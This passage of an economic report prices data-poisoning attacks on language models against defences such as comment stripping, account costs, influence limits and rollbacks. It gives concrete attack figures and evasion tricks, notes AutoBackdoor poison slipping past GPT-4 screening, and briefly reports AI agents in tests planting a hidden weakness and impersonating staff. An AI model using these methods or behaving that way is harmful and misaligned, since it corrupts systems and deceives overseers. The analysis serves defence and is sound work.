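Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of random clean ones, so undoing the change takes more training. They also move the weights in a direction almost unrelated to any in which clean data moves them. In the earlier calculation of how backdoors fade, this makes g_b · g_c close to zero, so more clean training has little effect on the backdoor.

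Patching has worked in some cases. Selective Synaptic Dampening, one of the eight methods, weakens the weights that matter most for the unwanted examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that it removed a simple image backdoor when the developer knew of only 10 per cent of the poison. In *Potion* (2024), Schoepf and Foster improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, found that success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker did therefore can't be sure they have picked the right method.

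An attacker can also increase the computation needed for repairs. Some unlearning methods track their approximation error and retrain the model when the error grows too large. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, in *Hard to Forget*, designed data that exploits this. As *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains, deleting their planted examples pushes the error over the limit and triggers the full retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

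### Roll back, retrain or patch

Rolling back to an earlier version is usually the cheapest repair if the poison arrived in a recent update. A developer who updates every five hours and notices the problem after a day loses about five updates. The developer also has to remove the poison from the stored data, or the model may learn it again in the next update. Rolling back is much less attractive when the poison was in the pretraining data, because the poison is likely to be scattered through the whole training run and the last clean version may be the previous generation of the model.

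*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens took 3,905 H100-hours. Computing needs grow roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so the next table estimates retraining costs by scaling up this figure and pricing each H100-hour at $2.74.

| Model and training set | Retraining from scratch | Patching with 10% of the computing |
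|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | $10,700 | $1,070 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | $2.0 million | $200,000 |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | $17.6 million | $1.8 million |

These figures leave out staff, failed runs and post-training, and the largest commercial models probably cost far more. Retraining the 70-billion-parameter model would also take almost four weeks on 10,000 chips.

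Since patching costs a tenth as much as retraining, it is worth trying first if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of success. But this holds only if the developer can tell whether the patch worked. A developer who wrongly believes it did saves the cost of retraining but leaves the attacker's effect in place.

Screening is cheap compared with repairs. Classifying 15 trillion tokens costs less than 1 per cent as much as training the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on them. Reading them all with the cheapest language model costs nearly as much as training the smaller model, but about a tenth as much as training the larger one.

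### When defence costs more than the crime

The same imbalance exists in other kinds of cybercrime. Anderson, Barton and colleagues made what they believe was the first systematic study of these costs in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012). Co-author Richard Clayton explains the categories in University of Cambridge slides (2012). Criminal revenue is what criminals receive, and direct losses are what the crime costs its victims. Indirect losses arise whether or not a crime succeeds, for instance when people lose confidence in online banking. Defence costs include antivirus software, spam filters and policing.

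For purely digital crimes, Anderson and colleagues concluded that indirect and defence costs may be about ten times what the criminals earn. They cite a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. If other spammers earned at the same rate, prevention cost more than 120 times the combined income of all spammers.

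Anderson, Barton and colleagues repeated the study in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). In their summary, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2019), they reported that the overall pattern had hardly changed, although smartphones and cloud services had transformed computing in the meantime. At a University of Cambridge (2020) conference, Clayton estimated that purely digital crime cost about 10 cents a person and defence about $100. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because much of that defence also protects against online banking fraud and similar crimes, which cost tens of dollars a person.

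High spending on defence may be justified, since criminals might earn far more if nobody filtered spam, but other measures might work better. *How much does cybercrime cost?* (2012) reports that the researchers wanted society to spend less on antivirus software and more on policing the internet.

The figures for poisoning could be equally lopsided. In the original example, the shoe seller expected a profit of $6,000. One pass of the small classifier costs nearly three times that, and retraining the 70-billion-parameter model costs about 2,900 times as much. However, poisoning would be harder to police than spam because a victim may not know that a crime took place.

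### People who could stop poison cheaply

Website owners and dataset maintainers can sometimes block poisoned data more cheaply than a model developer can find it later. But they gain little from doing so, because the harm from poisoning falls mostly on developers and their users. Economists call this an externality, a cost that someone's decision imposes on other people.

Suppose filtering planted comments costs a small forum $50 a year and spares its owner $20 of nuisance. Ten developers who train on the forum would each avoid an expected loss of $10. The filter is worth $120 in total, but the owner gets only $20 of that and won't install it. The developers could pay the owner the missing $30, but negotiating with each of hundreds of thousands of websites would cost far more than $30 per site. Changing the default settings of WordPress, which most sites with comments use, would be easier.

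There are far fewer dataset maintainers, so developers can deal with them directly. Six of the ten image datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now have hashes, even though the maintainers stood to gain little. But downloaders bear most of the burden of using the hashes, because a strict check also rejects many harmless images.

Model developers don't bear the full cost of poisoning. If a poisoned chatbot leads 10,000 people to buy shoes worth $5 less to each of them than the alternative, they lose $50,000 in total. The developer may lose nothing, especially if nobody notices, and so has too little reason to look for subtle poisoning.

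Defence can also benefit outsiders. The FineWeb team released its filtered data, so other developers can use it without paying to repeat the classification. Few companies will pay for such work if their competitors can use it for free, which is an argument for public funding.

### The case against robust models

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies shouldn't pay for robust models, meaning models that an attacker can't easily subvert. Robust models are usually less accurate, because they ignore weak patterns that are useful but easy to exploit. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy a robust one gives up, and α the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model fails on every attack, and all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

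z = α·A

If an ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, a robust model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worthwhile. If only one input in 100,000 is an attack, the robust model can give up no more than about a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy.

Training costs strengthen Raff and colleagues' case. They say robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. At 100 times, training the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would cost $200 million instead of $2 million.

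The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic. If an error caused by an attack costs w times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even point becomes

z = A·α·w / (1 − α + α·w)

With one attack in 100,000 inputs and w = 1,000, a robust model could give up almost one percentage point of accuracy. These values could apply to a coding agent with access to a company's passwords, but probably not to a chatbot that recommends shoes.

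Raff and colleagues consider poisoning so unlikely for the average company that its expected cost is close to zero. They reason that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. But they first made this argument in 2023, before researchers found that 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor. Raff and colleagues also found no real case of poisoning by outsiders with limited knowledge of the system, but they excluded attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay. The false "not spam" reports at Gmail also look like an exception to this finding.

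They recommend cheaper measures instead, such as having several people label the same example, regularly checking a sample of the model's answers and keeping old data to return to. They also suggest digitally signing each example together with its label, which would reveal any later change. A signature can't show that a web page was free of poisoned content when the crawler collected it, so signing works much better against tampering with stored data than against planted pages.

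The argument against robust training is convincing for most systems, but it does not apply to a filter that costs less than 1 per cent as much as training the model.

### What favours the defender

A developer pays for one filter, however many attackers there are. If 100 sellers each spend $2,000 on placements, they spend $200,000 in total, while the developer can screen everything they planted with a single $16,440 pass of the classifier. The developer can also compare documents across the whole corpus, which may reveal that a planted review that looks ordinary on its own resembles 4,000 others.

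Developers can also test their defences by mixing harmless imitation poison into their own data and counting how much of it the filter catches. Outside attackers seldom get such feedback, and they usually know little about the system. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for those with full knowledge. Those attacks altered the inputs to finished models, so the exact figures may not hold for poisoning.

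Developers lose part of this advantage when they publish their filters. The FineWeb team released its code, so an attacker could test planted text on it offline, as the HALFLIFE researchers did with the Dolma 3 software. A developer can use public tools and still leave the attacker unsure what will get through by adding a private filter at the end. However, if one filter covers the whole corpus, any kind of poison it can't detect will get through everywhere.

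## Which defences raise the attacker's cost enough

A defence can catch most of the poison without deterring the attacker. The shoe seller has $8,000 left for placements after the fixed cost and the expected loss from detection. If planting the data costs $320, a defence that triples this cost lowers the seller's profit from $7,680 to $7,040, so the seller still goes ahead.

A defence that matters has to push the cost above the expected income of someone who would otherwise have made money. It also must not leave that person with another method that pays about as well. Let Π be the attacker's profit without the defence, Π′ the profit with it, and S the profit from the best alternative. An attacker who would have chosen poisoning then loses

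Π − max(0, Π′, S)

In the original example, poisoning the weights earned $6,000 and the most expensive GEO subscription earned $3,850. Even a perfect defence of the weights would cost this seller only $2,150, because the seller would buy the subscription instead. A seller who can get the same result from the cheapest subscription, which earned $10,220, would never have poisoned the weights, so defending them would not affect that seller. Users may still gain if attackers switch to retrieval, where the effect is easier to undo.

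### Why a flat price fails

In 1992, two computer scientists proposed a defence against spam that is now called proof of work. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message, and the recipient's computer could check the solution almost instantly. Someone who sends a few emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer would not have enough computing time to send messages in bulk.

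Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day to run and that the spammer's wages added another $1. Some advertisers earned enough per sale to pay 0.1 cents per email, so a computer could cover the $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day. Each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to prevent the computer from sending that many.

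The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. Spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles took four times as long on slow ones, so honest senders could send only about eight times the average. Spammers could also steal computing time. If they controlled a million infected computers, keeping spam down to 1 per cent of legitimate email would take puzzles of nearly six minutes, and honest senders could send only four times the average.

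Laurie and Clayton then looked at how much email about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider sent on one weekday. Depending on the margin, the puzzles would have left 0.62 or 1.56 per cent of them unable to send some of their mail. Measured by the hour, the share rose to 5 or 13 per cent, because many people switch on their computer shortly before they write. In a later mailing-list exchange, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton argued that proof of work provides no way to distinguish good senders from bad ones, so stolen computers were more than a loophole in an otherwise sound scheme.

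A flat price on feedback votes would do even worse. If 200 votes are enough, the shoe seller can afford $40 for each, while few honest users would pay a cent to press a thumbs-up button. A price can work only if attackers pay much more than honest people do. Some researchers have argued that proof of work could achieve this by setting harder puzzles for senders with a bad reputation.

### Keeping planted text out

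Defences that lower the inclusion probability p make the attacker pay for more placements. For web text, the attacker's best case is the gibberish backdoor, which needs 250 comments in the training set. If 4 per cent of posted comments are included and each costs 5 cents, the attack costs about $320. A defence would have to cut the inclusion probability to 0.16 per cent to raise that cost 25-fold and use up the seller's $8,000. If changing a preference takes 10,400 comments instead, the attack loses money without any further defence.

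*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests removing user comments from pages before training, or filtering them separately, but does not test this. By the calculations above, the software would have to remove at least 96 per cent of planted comments. It would also remove honest ones, which matters most on pages where a reader's comment corrects the article or solves the problem.

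An attacker can respond to comment stripping by publishing whole pages. In the small check of FineWeb, one of 36 captured maze pages had reached the dataset. At that rate, an attacker would have to publish 9,000 pages to get 250 into the training set, which would cost $450 if each page costs as much as a comment. The rate is based on a single page, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Still, stripping comments may add little more than $100 to the attacker's costs.

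Developers can also give less weight to pages that anyone can write on. About 23 per cent of pages with comments accept them without an account. These pages make up less than 1 per cent of all crawled pages, so a developer could drop them without losing much data. The attacker would then need accounts on the remaining sites. Even if every comment required a 26-cent phone verification on top of the usual 5 cents, 6,300 comments would cost only about $2,000.

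The equivalent defence against attackers with their own websites is a limit on pages per domain. Spammers could buy domain names for under $1 each around 2011. At that price, a limit of ten pages per domain adds $900 to the cost of 9,000 pages, and a limit of one adds $9,000, which is enough to stop the seller. But a limit of one would discard nearly all of Wikipedia. A developer would have to relax the limit for sites with a good record, which would put honest new sites at a disadvantage and make expired domains with a good record more attractive to attackers.

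Filters that judge a document by its form are a weak obstacle. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that 66.5 per cent of the code samples from Poison Fountain contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but the StarCoder2 filters passed Poison Fountain code almost as often as ordinary code from GitHub. For text from crawler mazes, a small change in punctuation raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4 to 91.9 per cent, so an attacker who made that change would need 82 per cent fewer placements.

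Changing the timing of snapshots can be more effective, because it gives people a chance to remove bad material. The researchers who found the weakness in Wikipedia's snapshots used records of real edits to calculate the effect of two changes. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer time an edit, and volunteers would undo simple vandalism in time for 89.5 per cent of articles. If it held each snapshot for a day and then applied corrections from trusted editors, the share of vandalism removed would rise from 50 to 90 per cent, leaving a fifth as much in the snapshot. If the same factor applied to planted edits, getting 250 poisoned articles into the English snapshot would take about 19,000 edits instead of 3,800.

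Honest editors' latest changes would reach the snapshot a day late, but they would lose almost nothing else. Attackers could use fake accounts to repeat their edits, choose articles that few people watch, or write claims that look true. Comparing successive crawls of a web page and flagging new comments has a similar weakness, since a patient attacker can post early. This method would also flag active, honest discussions more often than abandoned pages.

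Content hashes stop someone who buys an expired domain and replaces its images, but they also reject many honest images. A more tolerant fingerprint would accept resized images, but an attacker could design a picture to match it. Hashes also don't stop a malicious comment that was already on the page when the crawler first copied it.

### Making accounts more expensive

The baseline attack on feedback uses 200 false votes with a cap of one vote per account, so the attacker needs 200 accounts. At $0.26 per American phone verification, the accounts cost $52 if every verification works and the attacker's labour is free. A defence would have to make the votes about 154 times as expensive to use up the seller's $8,000.

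Identity checks raise the cost per placement. C. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reports verification prices as low as $0.08. Stricter SIM rules raise prices well above that in Japan and elsewhere. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* lists an Australian verification at about $3, and a US number at about $3 for WhatsApp, where vetting is stricter, but only $0.08 for X.

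These prices are measured, but they don't prove what a new ID rule would achieve, because countries and platforms differ in other ways too. They are also far lower than the defence needs. Buying 200 accounts would cost $600 at $3 each, or $986 at Japan's price of $4.93, and the seller would still make about $7,000.

An age requirement raises the attacker's cost more if the provider is good at finding fake accounts. Suppose only accounts at least six months old can vote, and the provider closes half of the remaining fakes each month. Only one fake account in 64 survives, so an attacker who needs 200 votes has to buy 12,800 accounts for about $3,300. If the provider closes only a tenth each month, the attacker needs about 376 accounts and pays $98. Counting votes only after six months of a $20 monthly subscription would cost the attacker $24,000, but the provider would lose the feedback of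 everyone who doesn't pay.

Sellers of fake accounts also adapt quickly. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, then built software that recognised accounts registered from the same templates. It found 95 per cent of such fakes, and only about 58 in every million accounts it flagged were not fake. Just after Twitter acted on the results, 90 per cent of newly bought accounts arrived already suspended. The sellers never changed their prices, so a working account cost ten times as much as before. Two weeks later, 50 per cent arrived suspended, and a working account cost only twice as much as it had before Twitter acted.

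Strict checks also drive honest people away. Some pharmacies that advertised through spam began asking new customers for photo ID to keep out investigators, and one marketer said that only about 10 per cent of his orders were going through. Those customers had unusual reasons to hide their identity, but many chatbot users would also refuse to show a passport to rate an answer. If an attack depends on the share of false votes, it becomes cheaper when honest voters leave. A check that makes accounts 19 times as expensive, roughly the price difference between the United States and Japan, achieves nothing if 95 per cent of honest voters leave.

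### Limiting what each account can do

Without a cap, an attacker could cast all 200 votes from one account for 26 cents. A cap of one vote per account hardly affects ordinary users but raises the attacker's cost 200-fold, to $52. Under the same cap, the attack costs $986 with Japanese phone numbers, about $3,300 with well-policed six-month-old accounts, and $24,000 with paid accounts.

Fake accounts are not always used heavily. In a 2025 test on seven platforms, described in the Small Wars Journal, over 30,000 fake accounts produced more than 100,000 interactions, or about three each. A limit of one interaction per account would only have about tripled the number of accounts the sellers needed.

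*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a cap on each account's influence over predictions that adjusts to the account's record. Suppose a recommender expects Alice to give a pair of shoes three stars, and another user's five-star rating raises that prediction to 3.4. If Alice later gives the shoes four stars, the other user earns credit for making the prediction more accurate, but loses credit if she gives them two. An account with little credit can move the next prediction only slightly.

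The method, called the influence limiter, caps the harm an account can do at the good it has already done plus a small starting allowance. If the operator expects at most m fake accounts and will tolerate total damage D, the allowance is D/m. The fake accounts together can then cause a net error of no more than D, whatever ratings they give. Under this method, people also gain the most influence by rating honestly.

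With this protection, the recommender ignores much of what honest newcomers contribute at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(m/D), and that any method with the same guarantee must lose about that much in the worst case. With D = 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of 1,000 doubles the limit on lost information. But no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fakes, since it would have to ignore honest raters altogether.

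Account prices and influence limits therefore work better together. With $8,000, an attacker can buy about 30,800 accounts at $0.26 each, but only about 1,600 at $4.93. If D is again 1, preparing for the smaller number reduces the limit on lost information by more than a quarter. Higher account prices would therefore let the operator give honest newcomers influence sooner.

The limiter counts prediction errors, not money, so a shoe seller could earn credit with accurate ratings of socks and use it to promote one profitable pair of shoes. Its guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating, but a rating can also distort later predictions. The limiter also needs feedback on whether each prediction was right. Alice eventually rates her shoes, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice rarely reports back. And since most chatbot users vote only occasionally, few would build up much credit.

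Later work offers related guarantees. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol for people who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Each user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the average number of interactions and doesn't depend on how many users there are. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed provable protection for recommenders because new attacks and defences kept overtaking each other. These mathematical guarantees don't show what a real attacker would have to pay.

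### Training that takes more poison to change

Some training methods increase the poison count, n, by making the system less sensitive to unusual data. A shop that shows the median rating instead of the average is a simple example. Suppose 1,000 honest customers have rated a shoe, 600 of them with three stars, 200 with two and 200 with four. An attacker can raise the average from 3 to 3.2 with about 111 five-star ratings, but needs just over 600 to move the median from three stars to four. If each rating requires a $20 purchase, as in the earlier example, moving the median costs about $12,000, compared with about $2,200 for the average.

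However, the median would also hide a real problem that affected only the 200 dissatisfied customers. Similarly, a lower learning rate made an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo need 4.5 times as many examples, but it would also slow the model's learning from honest corrections.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, went further and calculated certificates, which are proven upper limits on the damage any attacker can do. Their attacker watches the model after every update and chooses the next poisoned item accordingly. Each new item has a fixed chance of being poisoned, and the attacker must choose from a limited range of values, for example because the developer rejects extreme ones. The certificate has the form

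average damage ≤ max over θ and z of [ℓ(θ) + E λ(θ′) − λ(θ)]

Here θ is the current weights, z is the poisoned item, and θ′ is the weights after the next update. ℓ(θ) is the damage at the current weights, E is the average over the random data, and λ assigns a score to every possible set of weights. The bracket adds the damage at one step to the expected change in the score. Over a long run the changes in the score cancel out, leaving the average damage. The limit holds for any λ, so the researchers look for one that makes the limit as low as possible.

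A developer can use the certificate to choose training settings that balance accuracy on clean data against the worst case under attack. Bose and colleagues tested this on pairs of image classes with 1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned, and every attack they tried did less damage than the certificate's upper limit. They also tested a simple reward model trained on people's ratings of how helpful and correct an AI's answers were, and found that poorly chosen settings left it vulnerable.

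The calculations cover only averages and linear models, which add up weighted features of the input. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning, which chatbots rely on, to future work. The image tests also covered only attackers who want to make the model less accurate overall. An attacker could instead make a model favour one brand while it stays accurate overall.

Extending such guarantees to chatbots could raise the attacker's costs greatly. Suppose a chatbot had ten million honest votes, and its training made any poison below 1 per cent of all votes harmless. An attacker would need about 101,000 accounts, which would cost about $26,000 at $0.26 each.

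### Ending the effect sooner

Testing before release and returning to an earlier version shorten T, the number of months an attack earns money. In the original example, the shoe seller makes no profit if the developer always corrects the bias within two months, however cheap placements are. That result depends on the seller's $3,000 fixed cost. If ready-made tools reduced it to zero, the comment attack would pay for itself in about 20 days and the vote attack in about 16.

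Finding the bias is the hard part for the developer. The attacker knows which brand to ask about and needs about 8,000 questions to detect a small shift. The developer may have to check 1,000 kinds of product, which takes 8 million questions for each version of the model. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 50 kinds of product will look suspicious even if no one has poisoned the model. The developer can save effort by testing only the most valuable products, but that would push attackers towards less valuable ones. These tests would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know.

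### Banks and courts

Criminals may find it easier to replace a website than to replace the bank that takes their customers' payments. In 2010, researchers began buying drugs, watches and software from shops that advertised through spam, and recorded every company involved. They found thousands of possible hosting providers and about 900 companies licensed to register domain names, but only three banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the goods advertised. A spammer could replace a domain for under $1, but needed days or weeks to arrange a new way to take card payments.

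A follow-up study covered two years of purchases, during which brand owners complained to the card companies about some of the sellers' accounts. After a complaint, the next successful purchase went through a different bank 69 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when an account disappeared without a complaint. No later purchase succeeded in 21 per cent of cases after a complaint, only slightly more than the 18 per cent without one. Complaints were still expensive for sellers, because a bank could keep money it had held back as security, in many cases more than $1 million.

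Complaints seemed to work best against sellers of pirated software. A large software company pursued each new account, and several sellers closed. Pharmacies adapted by disguising their payments as groceries or cosmetics, and by replacing brand-name drugs with generics to give brand owners less reason to complain. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that learned to block investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through, partly by sharing blacklists.

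Payment blocking would work poorly against the shoe seller, whose income comes from ordinary shoe sales that any bank will process. It could work better against the businesses that supply poisoners, such as sellers of fake accounts. Blocking payments to those suppliers would raise c in the profit formula rather than lower r, the attacker's monthly income.

The law can raise L, the expected loss from detection, without burdening ordinary contributors, but its effect depends on how often offenders are caught. A fine of $7,200, about the size of those in Shenzhen and Beijing, costs the seller only $360 on average if the chance of paying it is 5 per cent. At the same chance, an additional fine would have to be about $154,000 to remove the profit from the comment attack.

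### The defences compared

The next table applies these defences to the two baselines. The profits are this report's estimates, even where the underlying assumption was measured. Each row uses the seller's original income, fixed cost and expected loss, treats one euro as one dollar, and leaves out labour and upkeep. Each defence is applied alone unless the row lists two.

| Defence and assumption | Term | Basis of the assumption | Profit, web comments | Profit, feedback votes |
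|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with one vote per account | – | Measured prices and inclusion rate | $7,680 | $7,950 |
| Comment stripping removes 90% | p | Invented | $4,800 | No change |
| Comment stripping removes 99%, so the attacker publishes pages instead | p | One page found in FineWeb | $7,550 | No change |
| Provider suspends 90% of fake accounts before they vote | c | Measured on Twitter, soon fell to 50% | No change | $7,480 |
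| Phone numbers at Japanese prices | c | Measured price | No change | $7,010 |
| Accounts at least six months old, half of fakes closed each month | c | Invented | No change | $4,670 |
| Six months' subscription before voting | c | Invented rule, real price | No change | −$16,050 |
| Provider uses a random 10% of votes | p | Invented | No change | $7,480 |
| Japanese phone numbers and a random 10% of votes | c and p | Measured price, invented share | No change | −$1,860 |
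| Learning rate 16 times lower | n | Measured when fine-tuning one model | $6,560 | $7,770 |
| Training that makes poison below 1% harmless | n | Hypothetical for chatbots | −$2.5 billion | −$18,260 |
| Effect ends after two months | T | Invented | −$320 | −$50 |
| 5% chance of a further $7,200 fine | L | Real fine, invented chance | $7,320 | $7,590 |

Most of these defences fail alone, but some succeed in combination. Because the placement cost is c·n/p, changes to its three terms multiply. Requiring Japanese phone numbers makes votes 19 times as expensive, and using only a random tenth of the votes makes them ten times as expensive. Together they raise the cost 190 times, more than the 154 times needed. Discarding nine tenths of the votes might barely affect a provider that has many, but it would hurt one that has few, and a system that learns about rare subjects could lose its only honest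 votes.

The results also depend heavily on what the attacker earns. If the seller values a changed answer at $1,590 a month, the price of the most expensive GEO subscription, only $765 remains for placements. Japanese phone numbers or the weaker version of comment stripping would then be enough to stop the seller. Modest defences can therefore stop many ordinary businesses without stopping an intruder who expects $10,000 from each company.

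An attacker will use the cheapest method that works, so the developer has to compare the methods before paying to defend against any of them. Removing planted comments adds little to an attacker's costs if the attacker can plant whole pages for $450 instead, and nothing if 200 votes for $52 would have the same effect. Votes often won't, because a voter can only reward answers that the model already gives. But they may be enough for a brand of running shoe that chatbots already recommend, and in that case the developer should make accounts more expensive before improving its web filter. A seller who can no longer buy votes or get pages into the training data can still publish pages for the chatbot to retrieve.

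## How AI agents change costs on both sides

Many of the attacker's costs so far have included human labour, such as holding conversations with a chatbot before voting on its answers. AI agents can already do some of this work for much less. But they can't supply everything an attack needs, and developers can also use them for defence.

### Which parts of an attack get cheaper

An attacker has to write the text, find places to post it, run the accounts and test the result. The attacker also needs things that software can't produce by itself, such as phone numbers, domain names and identity documents, and has to wait for accounts to age or for the next model to come out.

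Language models have made writing very cheap. In the earlier example, an attacker posted 263,000 comments to get 10,400 into a training set. If a person earning the US federal minimum wage needs two minutes per comment, writing them all costs about $64,000. At 50 tokens per comment, a model priced at $10 per million tokens could write them for about $130. Sellers typically charge 5 cents per comment, including posting, which comes to about $13,000, so they presumably reuse text, pay far lower wages or already use software.

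Finding good places to post also takes a lot of reading. At the lowest Gemini price quoted earlier, a model can read a 1,000-token page for about a hundredth of a cent. Reading ten pages before choosing one would add only 2.5 per cent to the price of a 5-cent comment, and would pay for itself if it raised the inclusion probability from 4 to just over 4.1 per cent.

Less is known about what it costs to have agents run accounts. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the model spent 34 hours in one test trying to plant a hidden weakness in the project and used a false second identity to vouch for itself. *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI's list of publications, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents from an outside company's evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, but reached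 no private data. These cases show that agents can keep up a false identity for a while, but not what a network of 200 convincing accounts would cost.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider evidence on AI-assisted fraud and argues that phishing attackers no longer have to choose between sending many messages and tailoring each one. It infers this mainly from token prices rather than the expenses of an actual campaign, and notes that attackers often still need people to choose victims and carry out the campaign.

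### How far the total cost can fall

If a share s of the total cost becomes k times cheaper and the rest stays the same, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − s) + s/k

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. However large k becomes, the total can't fall below 1 − s. If writing makes up 90 per cent of an attack's cost, making it free cuts the total by 90 per cent, but if writing makes up only 10 per cent, the saving is 10 per cent.

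In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate how fast k grows. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five AI benchmarks at different times, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

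In the earlier example of 200 false votes, the labour for ten conversations per account cost $2.42 per account, or $483 in total. If each conversation takes 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, a model can hold all ten for 20 cents per account, about a twelfth of the labour cost. A year later, at Roodman and Bye's rate of decline, the model would cost 1/157 as much as the labour. The table assumes that nine in ten phone verifications work.

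| What each account needs | Total with human labour | Share that is labour (s) | With a model (k = 12) | A year later (k = 157) | If the conversations were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US phone number | $541 | 89% | $98 | $61 | $58 |
| Japanese phone number | $1,579 | 31% | $1,136 | $1,099 | $1,096 |
| US phone number and six months' subscription at $20 a month | $24,541 | 2% | $24,098 | $24,061 | $24,058 |

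The model cuts the attacker's cost by more than four fifths with American phone numbers, where labour makes up most of the cost, but by less than 2 per cent with paid subscriptions. Further progress in AI would save almost nothing more on subscriptions.

The 13-fold figure averages very different rates. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites other estimates ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for some levels of performance.

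Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. One reader commented that real work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, so its price probably falls more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, which makes prices fall faster than costs. The exact rate hardly affects the cost of the votes, however. If prices fell only fivefold in the next year, the attack with American numbers would cost $66 instead of $61.

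### Agents that prepare and test the poison

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of automating the preparation of a poisoning attack. An AI agent designed a backdoor, wrote the poisoned examples and fine-tuned a model on them. It revised unconvincing examples up to three times and discarded any that still looked odd. Producing 100 poisoned examples and training an 8-billion-parameter model on them took about 21 minutes and cost about 2 cents in model fees and 30 cents in computing.

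One of the backdoors made the model recommend a particular company whenever a question mentioned a certain type of product. With 100 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, it worked in 89 per cent of tests. With ten, it worked in 61 per cent. Hand-made poison worked at least as well, and one crude method reached 98 per cent with the same amount of poison. Automation therefore didn't make the attack stronger.

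The agent made the poison much harder to spot. When GPT-4 screened the examples, it caught nearly all of the crudest hand-made poison and 40 to 70 per cent of the subtler kinds, but only 5 to 8 per cent of the agent's. GPT-4 is an old model and a current one might catch more, but current agents presumably also write better poison.

The total of 32 cents leaves out most of an outside attacker's costs. Li and colleagues put their examples directly into the fine-tuning data, so the inclusion probability was one and they needed no accounts or websites. The method also did less well on a harder task, where a backdoor meant to make a model recommend accepting any academic paper worked at most 56 per cent of the time, even when half the training data was poisoned.

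Cheap experiments can still reduce an attacker's fixed cost. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a security researcher poisoned an open model for under $100 in about an hour. If the shoe seller could replace the whole $3,000 fixed cost with one such trial, the profit in the original example would rise from $6,000 to $8,900.

The seller can use a trial on an open model to estimate roughly how many poisoned examples it takes to compromise that model, but not how many planted pages will get past a commercial developer's filters or how the developer's post-training will change their effect. Agents do little to reduce this uncertainty unless the developer publishes its filters or updates its models often enough for the attacker to learn from the results.

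### Tailored attacks on many victims

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models let attackers combine the reach of a mass attack with the tailoring of a targeted one. In their simple model,

value of attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing the attack

Developing an attack used to cost so much that it was profitable only if it worked on a great many people, so attackers could do little to tailor it to each victim. With a language model, an attacker can study each victim separately, which raises the profit per victim. An attacker can also use the model to find weaknesses in products with few users, which lowers the development cost.

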